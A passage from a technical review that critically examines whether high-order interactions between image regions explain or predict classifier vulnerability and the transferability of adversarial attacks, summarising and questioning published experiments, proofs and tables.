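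Deng and colleagues explain the curve by what happens in training. A middle-order interaction is an average over a vast number of contexts, and the gradients from different contexts largely cancel. At the lowest and highest orders there are few contexts, so less cancels. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the strength of the training signal for order m is proportional to

(n−1−m) / (n(n−1)·√C(n−2,m))

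where C(n−2,m) is the number of contexts of size m.

The proof is not fully conclusive because it treats the gradients from different contexts as independent, which is doubtful when the contexts share most of their regions. The formula also predicts that the signal weakens far too quickly as the order rises. With 256 regions, the signal at order 13 would be tens of billions of times weaker than at order 0, yet measured interactions at that order are still strong. Deng and colleagues matched the measured curves by entering a much smaller n. They justified this by arguing that a network's features are highly redundant, but the good fit still depends partly on a number they were free to choose.

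Cancellation can affect the measurement as well as the training. If two regions reinforce each other in half of the contexts and interfere in the other half, their average interaction is close to zero even if each individual effect is large. This cannot happen at the lowest or highest order, where there is only one context. A weak average at the middle orders may therefore reflect inconsistent interactions rather than absent ones. To tell these cases apart, Ren and colleagues divide the absolute value of the average effect by the average absolute value of the effects. The ratio is 1 if the effect has the same sign in every context and 0 if the effects cancel completely.

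Whatever makes middle-order interactions weak, networks can learn to use them. In the 2021 study, Deng and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewarded these interactions. On CIFAR-10, AlexNet's accuracy fell only from 88.52% to 86.65%, and VGG-16's from 90.50% to 90.29%.

### Image interactions and perturbation interactions

The measurements described so far are of *image interactions*, in which regions of a picture jointly affect the classifier's score. Research on transfer often uses *perturbation interactions* instead, in which parts of an attacker's perturbation jointly raise the classifier's loss. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, define the reward as

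v(S) = L(x + δ_S) − L(x)

where L is the loss, x is the original image and δ_S is the perturbation with every part outside S set to zero. The formulas for Δv and for the orders stay the same, but the order now counts how many other regions carry their part of the perturbation. If changing one region raises the loss by 0.2, changing another raises it by 0.3, and changing both raises it by 0.9, their interaction at order 0 is 0.4.

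This definition avoids the masking problem because the picture stays fully visible, and a partly applied perturbation is still a small change to a normal photograph.

Measuring perturbation interactions takes far less computation without separating them by order. Zhang and colleagues show that the sum of interactions over all pairs of regions depends only on how much each region adds to the loss when it is perturbed first and when it is perturbed last. With 256 regions, that takes 514 loss values instead of millions. They compare this total, averaged over the pairs, with transfer. Results obtained this way combine all orders and do not isolate the high ones.

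The two kinds of interaction describe different things, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. They are easy to confuse because Sumiyasu and colleagues also study transfer, but measure image interactions in attacked pictures.

### Other measures of interaction

The *Harsanyi dividend* is defined for a set of any number of regions, not just a pair. It is the part of the set's joint effect that none of its smaller subsets explains. In the three-region cases, the only non-zero dividend belongs to the set {1,2,3} if the score depends on all three regions together, and to {1,2} if it depends on just those two. Dividends therefore show how many regions a pattern involves, which the order of a pairwise interaction does not. In work on dividends, "order" usually means the number of regions in the set, so "high-order" has a different meaning there. The drawback is that a full calculation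 requires an output for every possible subset. Deng and colleagues did this for small networks with 10 or 12 inputs, which have at most 4,096 subsets, and found that most dividends were close to zero. An image with 256 regions has about 10⁷⁷ subsets. The Shapley–Taylor index also covers groups larger than two. Integrated Hessians measures pairwise interactions using derivatives of the output, so it requires access to the network's internals. According to Zhang and colleagues, it also requires replacing the ReLU, a common type of unit in the network, with a smoother one.

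## Do high-order interactions predict how vulnerable a classifier is?

Attacks on convolutional networks change high-order interactions far more than low-order ones, but this doesn't show that a network with strong high-order interactions is easier to attack. Ren, Deng, Sumiyasu and their colleagues have all linked interactions to robustness, but none tested whether interactions measured on clean images predict how well a classifier will resist an attack. Their closest experiment used tabular data, and it found that networks that relied on high-order interactions were much easier to fool.

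### How an attack changes the interactions

Ren and colleagues measured interactions in ImageNet photographs before and after an attack. They used six convolutional networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, a wider ResNet, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16), each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. They attacked each network using PGD with full access to the network and a budget of 32/255, eight times the limit RobustBench sets for ImageNet. They adjusted the attack so that the network's raw score for the correct class fell by about 8 on each image. They defined the output v(S) as the logarithm of the probability of the correct class.

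In the standard ResNet-18, the attack lowered the average interaction at order 0.95n, where 95% of the patches are visible, from 0.01 to −0.059. This means that pairs of patches went, on average, from slightly reinforcing each other to weakening each other's effect. Interactions below order 0.5n barely changed. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-50 trained with randomised smoothing, a defence that teaches a network to classify noisy images. High-order interactions for the wrong class rose, as expected if the attack was building up evidence for that class.

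The table gives the share of the total change that occurred at six of the eleven orders they measured.

| Order | Standard ResNet-18 | Adversarially trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.3n | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| 0.5n | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| 0.7n | 6.6% | 10.0% |
| 0.9n | 21.9% | 14.4% |
| 0.95n | 38.3% | 16.0% |

These shares are unweighted, so they exaggerate how much the highest orders matter to the classifier's answer. With 256 patches, an interaction at 0.95n has about a tenth of the weight of one at 0.5n. In the standard network, the change at 0.95n is 18 times the change at 0.5n before weighting, but only about 1.7 times after. In the adversarially trained network, the change at 0.5n is about six times the change at 0.95n after weighting. High orders still account for most of the damage to the standard network, but the damage is spread over a much wider range of orders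 than the unweighted shares suggest.

Ren and colleagues also varied the strength of the attack on the standard ResNet-18. As they raised the number of PGD steps from 4 to 32, the change at order 0.95n grew from 0.23 to 0.61. The correlation between the number of steps and the change was 0.96 at that order and 0.98 at order 0.7n. Stronger attacks do more damage to interactions, but these correlations come from four attacks on a single network, so they don't compare one network with another.

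### An explanation of adversarial training

Ren and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with standard ones to connect interactions with robustness. They measured how consistently each pair of patches affects the correct class across different contexts. The effects were more consistent in the adversarially trained networks, especially at low orders. They infer that adversarial training teaches a network small local features that belong clearly to one class.

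Their explanation is that large features are made of small ones. The local features a standard network finds in a picture of a peacock might be vague enough for an attacker to assemble them into a bicycle. This is much harder if a network has learned local features that only fit a peacock, because the attacker then has to damage the local features themselves. That would explain why low and middle orders account for more of the change in adversarially trained networks.

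The account is plausible, but Ren and colleagues didn't test its central step, that clearer local features make high-order interactions resistant. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that an attacker needs a larger perturbation to do the same damage to a robust network, and a larger perturbation affects even a few isolated patches. In a separate experiment with a budget of 16/255, their perturbations against adversarially trained networks were about twice as large as those against standard ones. For ResNet-18, the overall distance between the clean and attacked images was 18.7 with adversarial training and 9.7 without it. A fairer comparison would use perturbations of equal size on both networks.

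These networks were robust because of how their developers trained them, and their interactions also differed. A tester who already knows that a supplier used adversarial training would expect the model to be more robust without measuring any interactions.

### Removing pixels from attacked images

If the attack works through high-order interactions, removing them should undo it. Ren and colleagues tested this with dropout, here meaning that they deleted a share of the attacked image's pixels at random and replaced each with the average of the pixels around it. They prove that when a share α of the pixels is missing, the average output contains no interactions of order higher than about (1−α)n.

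Replacing 30% of the pixels restored the correct label for 44.1% of the attacked images on the standard ResNet-18, 52.3% on ResNet-50 and 56.4% on DenseNet-161. Replacing fewer pixels corrected fewer images; on ResNet-18, replacing 10% corrected 19.6%.

The result is weaker evidence than it looks. Ren and colleagues stopped each attack as soon as it succeeded, so the attacked images lay just past the decision boundary, where almost any disturbance might push some of them back. Filling gaps from neighbouring pixels also smooths the image, which can remove a fine perturbation whatever the order of its interactions. Dropout also reduces the weight of lower-order interactions. At α = 0.3, the weight falls by 30% at order 0 and by 60% at order 0.5n.

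The comparison with Cutout supports the same conclusion. Cutout hides one square covering a quarter of the image, so it also removes every interaction that needs more than 75% of the pixels to be visible. It corrected only 7.1% of the images on ResNet-18, while dropout with 20% of the pixels missing corrected 35.6%. Cutout may sometimes hide the object itself, which would lower its score, but a gap this large suggests that most of the recovery came from something other than removing high-order interactions. Mild blurring or random noise would have been a useful control.

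### Networks trained to favour certain orders

A better way to test for cause and effect is to change the interactions and see whether robustness follows. Deng and colleagues did this with an extra term in the training loss, like the one they used to strengthen middle-order interactions. It uses two random sets of visible inputs, S₁ and S₂, where S₁ is part of S₂ and the sets contain fractions r₁ and r₂ of all the inputs:

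Δu = average of [v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁)]

The larger set has r₂/r₁ times as many inputs as the smaller one, so the effects of single inputs cancel. This leaves interactions of orders up to r₂n, with the greatest weight near r₁n. Training can then strengthen these interactions by rewarding correct classification based on Δu alone, or weaken them by penalising confident predictions based on Δu alone.

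Deng and colleagues made low-order networks by weakening high-order interactions, and high-order networks by weakening low-order ones. For middle-order networks, they strengthened interactions of orders 0.3n to 0.7n. They used PGD to attack five-layer and eight-layer networks on two tabular datasets, Census and Commercial. The table gives the percentage of attacked records that each network still classified correctly.

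| Type of network | Census, 5 layers | Census, 8 layers | Commercial, 5 layers | Commercial, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-order | 42.4 | 44.7 | 29.8 | 28.9 |
| Normal | 38.2 | 39.3 | 27.0 | 25.9 |
| Middle-order | 15.9 | 18.1 | 23.7 | 22.6 |
| High-order | 7.3 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 20.6 |

The ranking is the same in all four columns, and on the Census data the differences are large. These results are the best evidence that the order of a network's interactions affects its robustness. Deng and colleagues conclude that vulnerability comes mainly from high-order interactions.

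The results for the middle-order networks complicate that conclusion. For the five-layer networks on Census, accuracy under attack is 22 percentage points lower for the middle-order network than for the normal one, and only another 9 points lower for the high-order network. The low-order network does just 4 points better than the normal one. These figures support the idea that low-order interactions protect a network at least as well as they support the idea that high-order interactions make it vulnerable. A tester might therefore do better to measure the low orders.

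Deng and colleagues also used only one attack, PGD, with 100 steps on Census and 50 on Commercial. The extra loss terms could have changed the gradients that PGD follows, in which case PGD could miss adversarial examples and make a network seem more robust than it is. Running several different attacks, including one that needs no gradients, would help rule this out.

Above all, these networks classify tabular data rather than images. They have only 10 or 12 inputs, so a "high-order" interaction involves fewer than a dozen columns. The perturbation budget was 0.6 for Census and 0.2 for Commercial, and there is no obvious way to compare a change of 0.6 in a census column with a barely visible change to a pixel. Small effects can also add up across the thousands of pixels in an image, whereas these tables have at most 12 columns.

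Deng and colleagues trained image networks in the same way, using AlexNet and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, but used them to study other properties. High-order versions fitted the training data closely but generalised worse. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the gap between training and test loss was 0.40 for the low-order version, 0.51 for the normal one and 0.61 for the high-order one. High-order versions also depended more on the overall layout of the picture, and did better when the visible patches formed one central block than when they were scattered. Deng and colleagues report no attacks on these networks, although attacking them would test whether high-order interactions predict vulnerability.

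### Convolutional networks and transformers

Ren and colleagues used six ImageNet classifiers, all convolutional. Sumiyasu and colleagues included transformers and found a much weaker pattern in them. They attacked 50 ImageNet photographs with I-FGSM at a budget of 16/255. In ResNet-18, interactions of orders 0.8n to 1.0n became strongly negative. In Swin-T, they shifted only slightly, and from the middle orders upwards the typical values were still spread almost evenly between positive and negative. AlexNet behaved like ResNet-18, and DeiT-Ti, another small transformer, behaved much like Swin-T.

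Sumiyasu and colleagues suggest that the smaller shift may explain why Swin-T is more robust. They measured robustness separately on 1,000 correctly classified images per model:

| Budget | ResNet-18 fooled | Swin-T fooled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25/255 | 65.2% | 54.5% |
| 0.5/255 | 92.4% | 76.7% |
| 1/255 | 99.6% | 93.7% |
| 2/255 | 100% | 99.3% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 100% |

Swin-T is harder to fool, but only when the perturbation is tiny. At 16/255, the budget at which the two networks' interactions look so different, the attack fooled both networks every time. An attack can succeed completely while hardly shifting the high-order interactions, so a tester who took a small shift as a sign of safety would be badly wrong about Swin-T.

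Strong high-order interactions are not specific to attacks either. Sumiyasu and colleagues found moderately stronger high-order interactions and weaker low-order ones in photographs that the networks misclassified because of heavy fog than in correctly classified clean images. Random noise had a similar effect on three of the four networks.

Predicting vulnerability requires measurements taken before an attack. On clean images, the four networks had similar curves of interaction strength, and ResNet-18 and Swin-T differed most clearly in the signs of their interactions at order 0. These two networks differ in robustness at small budgets, but the strength of their high-order interactions did little to predict that difference. Two networks are far too few to settle the question, but this comparison doesn't support using high-order interactions as a predictor.

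### How much of the effect comes from the measurement?

To measure a low-order interaction in an attacked image, a researcher covers most of the image, which also hides most of the perturbation. At order 0.05n, at most 14 of the 256 patches are visible, leaving about 5% of the perturbation. In the linear stop-sign example, the full perturbation lowered the score by 3.14, but 5% of it would lower the score by less than 0.2. Adversarial perturbations work by adding up many tiny effects, so low-order measurements will tend to show little change whatever kind of feature the attack damages.

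Ren and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for the sensitivity of high orders that relies on the same fact. They replace the usual output with the entropy of the classifier's answer, which is a measure of its uncertainty. They then prove that

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) = average over contexts S of MI(Xᵢ; Xⱼ; Y | X_S)

The right-hand side is a form of conditional mutual information, roughly the information about the answer Y that patches i and j share once the patches in S are known. It can be negative. In a high-order interaction, S contains nearly the whole image and therefore nearly the whole perturbation, so Ren and colleagues conclude that an attack disrupts high-order interactions more.

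The equation is a general fact about information and doesn't include an attack. The conclusion comes from the informal remark that a larger context contains more of the perturbation, which applies equally to random noise. Neither shows how vulnerable a given network is, or why one network should be more vulnerable than another.

The proof also doesn't match the experiments, because it uses entropy and they use the log-probability of the correct class. Ren and colleagues argue that entropy roughly falls as this log-probability rises, but only when the classifier's answer is correct. A successful attack makes the answer wrong. If the network is confident in that wrong answer, both entropy and the log-probability of the correct class are low, so they no longer move in opposite directions.

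A large change at high orders doesn't show that the attack damaged large features, either. If an attack destroys the three-region pattern from the earlier example, the interaction between two of its regions falls by 0.96 at order 243 but only 0.05 at order 12.

In fact, the average interaction need not say anything about particular pairs. Let V(k) be the average output when k randomly chosen patches are visible. If we average over all pairs and all contexts of size m, the four terms in the definition of an interaction become

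average I⁽ᵐ⁾ = V(m+2) − 2V(m+1) + V(m)

The average interaction at a given order measures how sharply the curve of V bends as more of the image appears. A strongly negative average at high orders means that each of the last few patches uncovered raises the output less than the one before, or lowers it more. Testers can measure this by covering random patches and recording the output, without studying pairs. The equation doesn't apply exactly to samples of neighbouring patches, or to interaction strength, which ignores signs before averaging.

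Masking can't fully explain the results. It hides most of the fog in a foggy picture, yet Sumiyasu and colleagues still saw low-order interactions weaken, so the method can detect damage at low orders when each patch changes enough. Masking by itself also doesn't explain the contrast between ResNet-18 and Swin-T, since Sumiyasu and colleagues used the same procedure for both. One could measure the remaining effect by building a new attack for each masked image, using only the visible patches. If low-order interactions still barely changed, they would be robust in a more meaningful sense.

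### What a test of prediction would need

A proper test would use several dozen image classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers, with and without adversarial training. Researchers would measure interactions on clean images before running any attack. They would have to decide in advance which orders to use, whether to keep the signs, how to fill the covered patches, and which output to record. Otherwise they could try many versions of the score and report whichever happened to match the results.

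They would then measure robustness with a strong set of attacks, such as AutoAttack, on images that each model classifies correctly. For each image, they would find the smallest perturbation that fools the model, and use the median as the model's robustness score. A single large budget such as 16/255 would not distinguish ordinary models, because it fools them every time.

Next, the researchers would fit the relationship on some of the models and predict the robustness of the rest. The held-out models should come from families that weren't used in the fit, because a ResNet-34 is likely to resemble a ResNet-18 for reasons unrelated to interactions. Results should also be reported separately for standard and adversarially trained models. If the two groups are combined, almost any measure that adversarial training changes will appear to predict robustness, even if it can't rank the models within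 either group.

The high-order score would also be worth measuring only if adding it to simpler predictors reduced the prediction error on held-out models. These predictors should include accuracy on clean images, the training method, the average size of the loss gradient, and accuracy under random noise. They should also include the masking curve V(k), because it contains the same information as the signed average over all pairs, and low-order interactions, given the results on tabular data.

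The computation required makes measuring interactions harder still to justify. With the sampling settings that Deng and colleagues used for images, measuring a single order takes 4 million outputs per model. A tester who has the weights could instead measure the model's robustness to a 100-step attack directly, using 100,000 gradient calculations for 1,000 images. Without the weights, the tester could use the same 4 million queries to run a query-based attack on at least 4,000 images, based on NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries per image.

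## Do high-order interactions predict which attacks transfer?

Perturbations whose parts depend less on one another tend to transfer better between convolutional networks. Most of the evidence combines interactions of all orders, so it doesn't isolate the effect of high-order ones. A tester could use an interaction score to tell a crude attack from an improved one, but probably not to rank several good attacks against an unseen model.

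### A negative correlation

Plain many-step attacks tend to overfit to the surrogate and so transfer worse than one-step attacks. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) noticed that many-step perturbations also have larger interactions, and therefore proposed that larger interactions go with worse transfer.

They tested this on two ResNets and two DenseNets, another family of convolutional networks, by transferring attacks from each family to the other. They varied how heavily the attack penalised large pixel changes, and stopped every attack at the same overall perturbation size. On the surrogate, they measured the average interaction between patches of the perturbation. On the target, they measured how much the attack raised the score of the top wrong class relative to the correct one. They report a strong negative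 correlation, with settings that produced larger interactions doing less damage to the target.

Each point in this correlation is an average over all the test images for one setting of one kind of attack. Averaging removes the variation between images, so the relationship may be much weaker for a single image. The points also can't be used to compare different attack methods, as a tester would want to do. And the settings changed how evenly the perturbation covered the image, which could affect transfer by itself.

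### Penalising interactions

A stronger test is to reduce the interactions deliberately. Xin Wang and colleagues added a penalty to PGD, so that it looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

L(x + δ) − λ · (average interaction)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers, repeated the experiment in 2022 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with a budget of 16/255 and 100 steps. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each target without and with the penalty, averaged over three runs. All the networks are convolutional.

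| Surrogate | SENet-154 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2 → 41.2 | 29.1 → 43.7 | 23.0 → 36.4 | 18.6 → 29.0 |
| VGG-16 | 52.9 → 71.2 | 39.3 → 57.6 | 49.3 → 68.6 | 29.7 → 49.2 |
| ResNet-34 | 33.1 → 64.4 | 27.4 → 56.9 | 23.9 → 59.3 | 21.1 → 49.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 33.9 → 61.1 | 28.1 → 53.6 | 25.0 → 50.6 | 22.4 → 46.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 46.1 → 70.3 | 37.3 → 61.1 | 37.1 → 62.1 | 28.9 → 53.5 |
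| DenseNet-201 | 50.9 → 73.9 | 39.5 → 61.6 | 36.5 → 63.7 | 34.2 → 56.4 |

The penalty raised success by 10 to 35 percentage points in every case. Success also rose with λ on the two surrogates where the researchers varied it. Against three defended systems trained partly on adversarial examples from other networks, the penalty raised the success of attacks built on ResNet-34 from 5.7–10.0% to 14.3–26.5%.

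The rates in the table are higher than an attacker without access to the target could expect, because for each image the researchers used whichever of the 100 steps had worked best on that target for the other images. They treated plain PGD the same way, so this shouldn't have favoured the penalty.

The penalty can also reduce success on the surrogates and on models close to them. In 2020, Xin Wang and colleagues used ResNet-34, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121 together as surrogates. The penalty raised the attack's success rate on Inception-ResNet-v2 from 59.1% to 78.4%, but lowered it on ResNet-152 from 99.9% to 94.1% and on DenseNet-201, which is closely related to DenseNet-121, from 96.8% to 94.0%.

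It is less clear that smaller interactions caused the gains. To estimate the average interaction, the researchers choose 32 of the 256 patches at random and compute

v(all patches) − v(all except these 32) − v(only these 32) + v(none)

where v is the damage done by the part of the perturbation in those patches. They repeat this 32 times at every step. Suppose that L and v were the same function and λ were 1, the value they used for ResNets. The terms for the full perturbation would then cancel, leaving an attack that maximises v(all except these 32) + v(only these 32). It would look for a perturbation that still works when an eighth of it is missing, and also when only an eighth of it is present. In the experiments L and v differ, but they are close once an attack has clearly succeeded.

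The gain might therefore come from averaging over many altered versions of the attack, as several other successful methods do. VR, for example, averages gradients over copies of the image with random noise added. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, Zhang and colleagues found that VR fooled Inception-v3 on 74.3% of images, compared with 61.1% for PGD with the penalty. The penalty requires about 65 network evaluations per step, while plain PGD requires one. A fair control would use the same amount of computation on noisy copies and compare both the interactions and the success rates.

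### Why extra steps increase interactions

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of extra steps by the way the loss curves. Near an image, they approximate it as

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient, and the Hessian matrix H describes how the gradient changes as each pixel changes. Under this approximation, the interaction between pixels a and b is δₐHₐᵦδᵦ. The sum over all pairs, including each pixel with itself, is δᵀHδ, which measures how sharply the loss curves upwards in the direction of the attack.

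A many-step attack recomputes the gradient at each step, and the gradient grows fastest in the directions where the loss curves upwards most sharply. The attack therefore moves increasingly far in those directions. With infinitely many tiny steps whose sizes add up to β, the movement in a direction with curvature c is the original gradient in that direction multiplied by (e^(βc) − 1)/c. With a single step of size β, the multiplier is β.

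For example, suppose there are two directions with a gradient of 1 each, curvatures of 2 and 0, and β = 1. One step moves the image by 1 in each direction. Many small steps move it by 3.19 in the curved direction and 1 in the flat one. Shrinking the second perturbation to the same overall size as the first reduces these movements to 1.35 and 0.42. The total interaction is then 2 × 1.35², or about 3.6, compared with 2 for the one-step attack.

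The approximation is quadratic, so the interaction between two pixels doesn't depend on which other pixels the attacker has changed. It is therefore the same at every order, and the proof can't be used to distinguish high-order interactions from low-order ones. The most direct support for a special role for high orders comes from Zhang and colleagues, who report that high-order perturbation interactions account for most of the damage to the surrogate and transfer less well than low-order ones. Any difference between orders must come from the parts of the loss that the approximation leaves out.

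The proofs also assume that training and attack both use the usual classification loss, and that the perturbation doesn't significantly change which units in the network are active. The second assumption is doubtful for perturbations of 16/255, since even a one-step attack can move an image into a different linear piece of the network's function. The proofs leave out PGD's use of gradient signs and its limit on the change to each pixel.

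Finally, the proofs compare attacks with the same overall size or the same total step length, whereas most experiments fix the largest change allowed per pixel. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full amount allowed, which PGD usually doesn't, so part of FGSM's better transfer may come from making a larger change overall.

### The surrogate's second choice

Zhang and colleagues explain why large interactions should hurt transfer by looking at the probabilities that networks give to incorrect classes. Two networks may both classify an image as "cat", but one may rank "dog" second while the other ranks "horse" second. An attack on the first network tends to push the image towards "dog", which may have little effect on the second. If the first network instead spreads its remaining probability evenly over several similar animals, the attack mainly weakens "cat", which should work on both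 networks.

The researchers prove, again under simplifying assumptions, that a more even spread over the wrong classes makes the interactions of a one-step attack smaller. They don't prove that an even spread improves transfer. They assume that networks usually disagree about the second-best class and that this disagreement hurts transfer. They also point out that a completely even spread over all classes would transfer poorly, so a more even spread can't always improve transfer.

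The assumption is plausible for ImageNet, which has many similar classes. But in the early experiments on handwritten digits, different models that misread an attacked digit usually chose the same wrong digit. Researchers could test the explanation directly by comparing transfer on images where the surrogate and target share a second choice with transfer on images where they don't.

The argument also applies mainly to untargeted attacks and leaves open whether interactions predict the transfer of targeted ones. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses which wrong class the model should predict, so the surrogate's second choice no longer determines the direction of the perturbation.

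### Twelve methods with smaller interactions

Zhang and colleagues argue that twelve methods of improving transfer all produce smaller interactions than a plain attack does, although their inventors had other aims. The argument is stronger for some methods than for others.

| Method | What the attacker does | Basis for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| MI | Adds momentum from earlier gradients | Proof for a simplified form of momentum |
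| LinBP | Ignores activation functions when computing gradients | Proof for two classes |
| Adversarially trained surrogate | Builds the attack on a defended network | Proof for the average over images |
| PI | Moves excess perturbation to neighbouring pixels | Proof for two classes |
| IA | Fine-tunes the surrogate to produce more unusual images | Proof for one-step attacks |
| RAP | Seeks a perturbation that survives a further harmful change | Proof for infinitely many tiny steps |
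| IL | Refines an existing perturbation using middle-layer features | Proof for infinitely many tiny steps |
| VR | Averages gradients over noisy copies | Proof for one-step attacks |
| FI | Disrupts features that stay important under random masking | Argument about high and low orders |
| SGM | Gives more weight to gradients that bypass some layers | Similarity to dropout |
| Ghost | Randomly alters the surrogate | Similarity to SGM and VR |
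| FD | Replaces the later layers with small networks | Small networks are closer to linear |

Even where the proofs hold, they compare each method only with a plain attack, so they don't rank the twelve methods against one another. They also don't cover two well-known methods on the researchers' list, both of which compute gradients on shifted or resized copies of the image. These two belong to the same class as OPS, one of the most successful attacks in the 2026 benchmark.

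A more basic problem is that a score measured only on the surrogate can't account for an effect that depends on the target. In tests by Djilani and colleagues, an adversarially trained surrogate helped only against defended targets. If smaller interactions always improved transfer, it should have helped against every target.

Zhang and colleagues' claim that smaller interactions are the essential reason for better transfer goes further than their evidence. In their experiments, attacks with a penalty on interactions transfer better, but the penalty also changes the attacks in other ways. Their proofs for the twelve methods show at most that interactions fall when transfer improves. Smoother gradients or a flatter loss could produce both effects.

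### Opposite results for ResNet-18 and Swin-T

The hypothesis may not hold for transformers. Sumiyasu and colleagues also tested how well their 50 attacked photographs transferred from ResNet-18 and from Swin-T. At each order, they split the images into halves with higher and lower average interactions and compared how often each half fooled other models. The targets were ResNet-18, Swin-T, AlexNet, ShuffleNet and MobileNet. Images with higher high-order interactions transferred better from ResNet-18 but worse from Swin-T.

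With about 25 images in each half, one image changes a success rate by four percentage points. If the true rate is near 50%, a gap of up to about 28 points between the halves could easily be chance. Using the same images at every order and for every target doesn't solve this problem. The experiment also compares different images, some of which may be easier to attack on any network, whereas Xin Wang and colleagues compared different perturbations of the same images.

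Sumiyasu and colleagues measured image interactions, while Xin Wang and colleagues measured perturbation interactions, so the ResNet-18 result doesn't necessarily contradict the negative correlation. The two kinds of interaction can even have opposite signs. If two parts of a perturbation reinforce each other in raising the loss, their perturbation interaction is positive. Image interactions are measured on the log-odds of the correct class, which fall as the loss rises, so the same reinforcement counts as negative.

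Attacked images with higher image interactions may therefore have smaller perturbation interactions. If so, the ResNet-18 result supports the hypothesis, and only the Swin-T result conflicts with it. However, the two kinds of interaction are only loosely related, because hiding a patch removes part of the picture as well as part of the perturbation.

Researchers could settle this by building several attacks on each image, using both convolutional networks and transformers as surrogates, and measuring both kinds of interaction at each order. They could then check which measure predicts transfer among attacks on the same image. If smaller perturbation interactions went with better transfer from both types of surrogate, the apparent conflict would come from the choice of measure. If the relationship reversed for transformers, the hypothesis would apply only to convolutional networks.

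High-order features might contribute to a model's vulnerability without helping attacks transfer. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) reports that patterns involving many inputs changed more under a PGD attack than patterns involving few, and that adversarial training made the patterns in different networks more alike. If large patterns are fragile and specific to one network, an attack that disrupts them will fool the surrogate but few other models. However, the experiment used a budget of 64/255 and defined order as the number of inputs in a pattern, so it doesn't test the hypothesis about pairs.

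### Later uses of the hypothesis

Other researchers have used the correlation to justify new attacks. *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) proves that its method gives smaller interactions than MI-FGSM and treats this as confirmation that the method transfers better. *Semantic-Aligned Adversarial Evolution Triangle for High-Transferability Vision-Language Attack* (2024) derives smaller interactions than those of an earlier attack, SGA, and makes the same inference for models that combine images and text. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (November 2026) also uses smaller interactions to support a new method, but acknowledges that several factors affect transfer.

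The correlation between smaller interactions and better transfer is a premise of these arguments, so they don't test it. Xin Wang and colleagues measured it by varying the settings of one attack on four convolutional image classifiers, so it needs to be tested on vision-language models before anyone relies on it there. Good success rates for the new attacks wouldn't be enough, because researchers would also need to show that smaller interactions predicted which attacks did best.

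### Ranking attacks on an unseen model

Xin Wang and colleagues measured the average interaction for PGD, SGM and VR on four surrogates, which allows a rough check of how well an interaction score would rank attacks.

| Surrogate | PGD | SGM | VR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 0.422 | −0.012 | 0.097 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.926 | 0.037 | 0.270 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.909 | 0.395 | 0.242 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.784 | 0.308 | 0.137 |

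The researchers tested these attacks on 26 combinations of surrogate and target. In all of them, PGD had the largest interactions and the lowest success rate, so the score could be used to identify the weakest attack.

Choosing between SGM and VR is harder. The attack with smaller interactions was more successful in 18 of 26 combinations in the 2020 version and in 21 in the 2022 version, which averaged three runs. Guessing would be right in about 13 of the 26. The result is encouraging, but it rests on only four comparisons of interactions, one for each surrogate.

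The score is also a poor guide to which surrogate to use, partly because different networks produce raw scores on different scales. PGD had much smaller interactions on ResNet-34 than on DenseNet-201, yet in the 2022 tests it fooled Inception-v3 with only 27.4% of the images crafted on ResNet-34, compared with 39.5% of those crafted on DenseNet-201.

No score measured only on the surrogate can rank attacks correctly for every target, because the best attack depends on the target. In the 2026 benchmark by Xiaosen Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, PI-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 57.9% of images and MI-FGSM fooled it on 37.4%. On Swin, MI-FGSM did better, with 28.1% against 20.6%. Any single ranking of the two attacks would have been wrong for one of these targets.

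The linear stop-sign classifiers show the same limit, because their interactions are always zero, yet the attack transferred to some targets and not to others. Small interactions also aren't enough to make an attack work. Xin Wang and colleagues found smaller interactions in random noise than in many-step attacks of the same size, and noise rarely fools a classifier. A tester would therefore have to compare only perturbations that succeed on the surrogate and are similar in size.

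A tester who has several other models can measure transfer more directly by checking whether the perturbation fools them. With five held-out models, this takes five evaluations per perturbation, while calculating the average interaction exactly takes hundreds of loss values.

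## What else explains or predicts transfer?

An interaction score describes a perturbation on the surrogate, but transfer also depends on how closely the target resembles the surrogate. To study that resemblance, researchers have compared the patterns models learn from their data, how they store features, their gradients and their internal activity. Most of these comparisons require access to the target, so a tester who has only surrogates can't use them directly.

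### Shared non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same useful but brittle patterns. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the paper defines a feature as any function f(x) that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker makes the worst change to each image that the budget allows. A useful feature that fails this condition is a *non-robust feature*.

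Suppose every stop sign in a set of photographs had stripes on it with a strength of 1/255, and every yield sign had the same stripes with light and dark swapped. A network could classify the signs perfectly from stripes that no person would notice. An attacker with a budget of 2/255 could swap the light and dark stripes in any picture and fool every network that relied on them.

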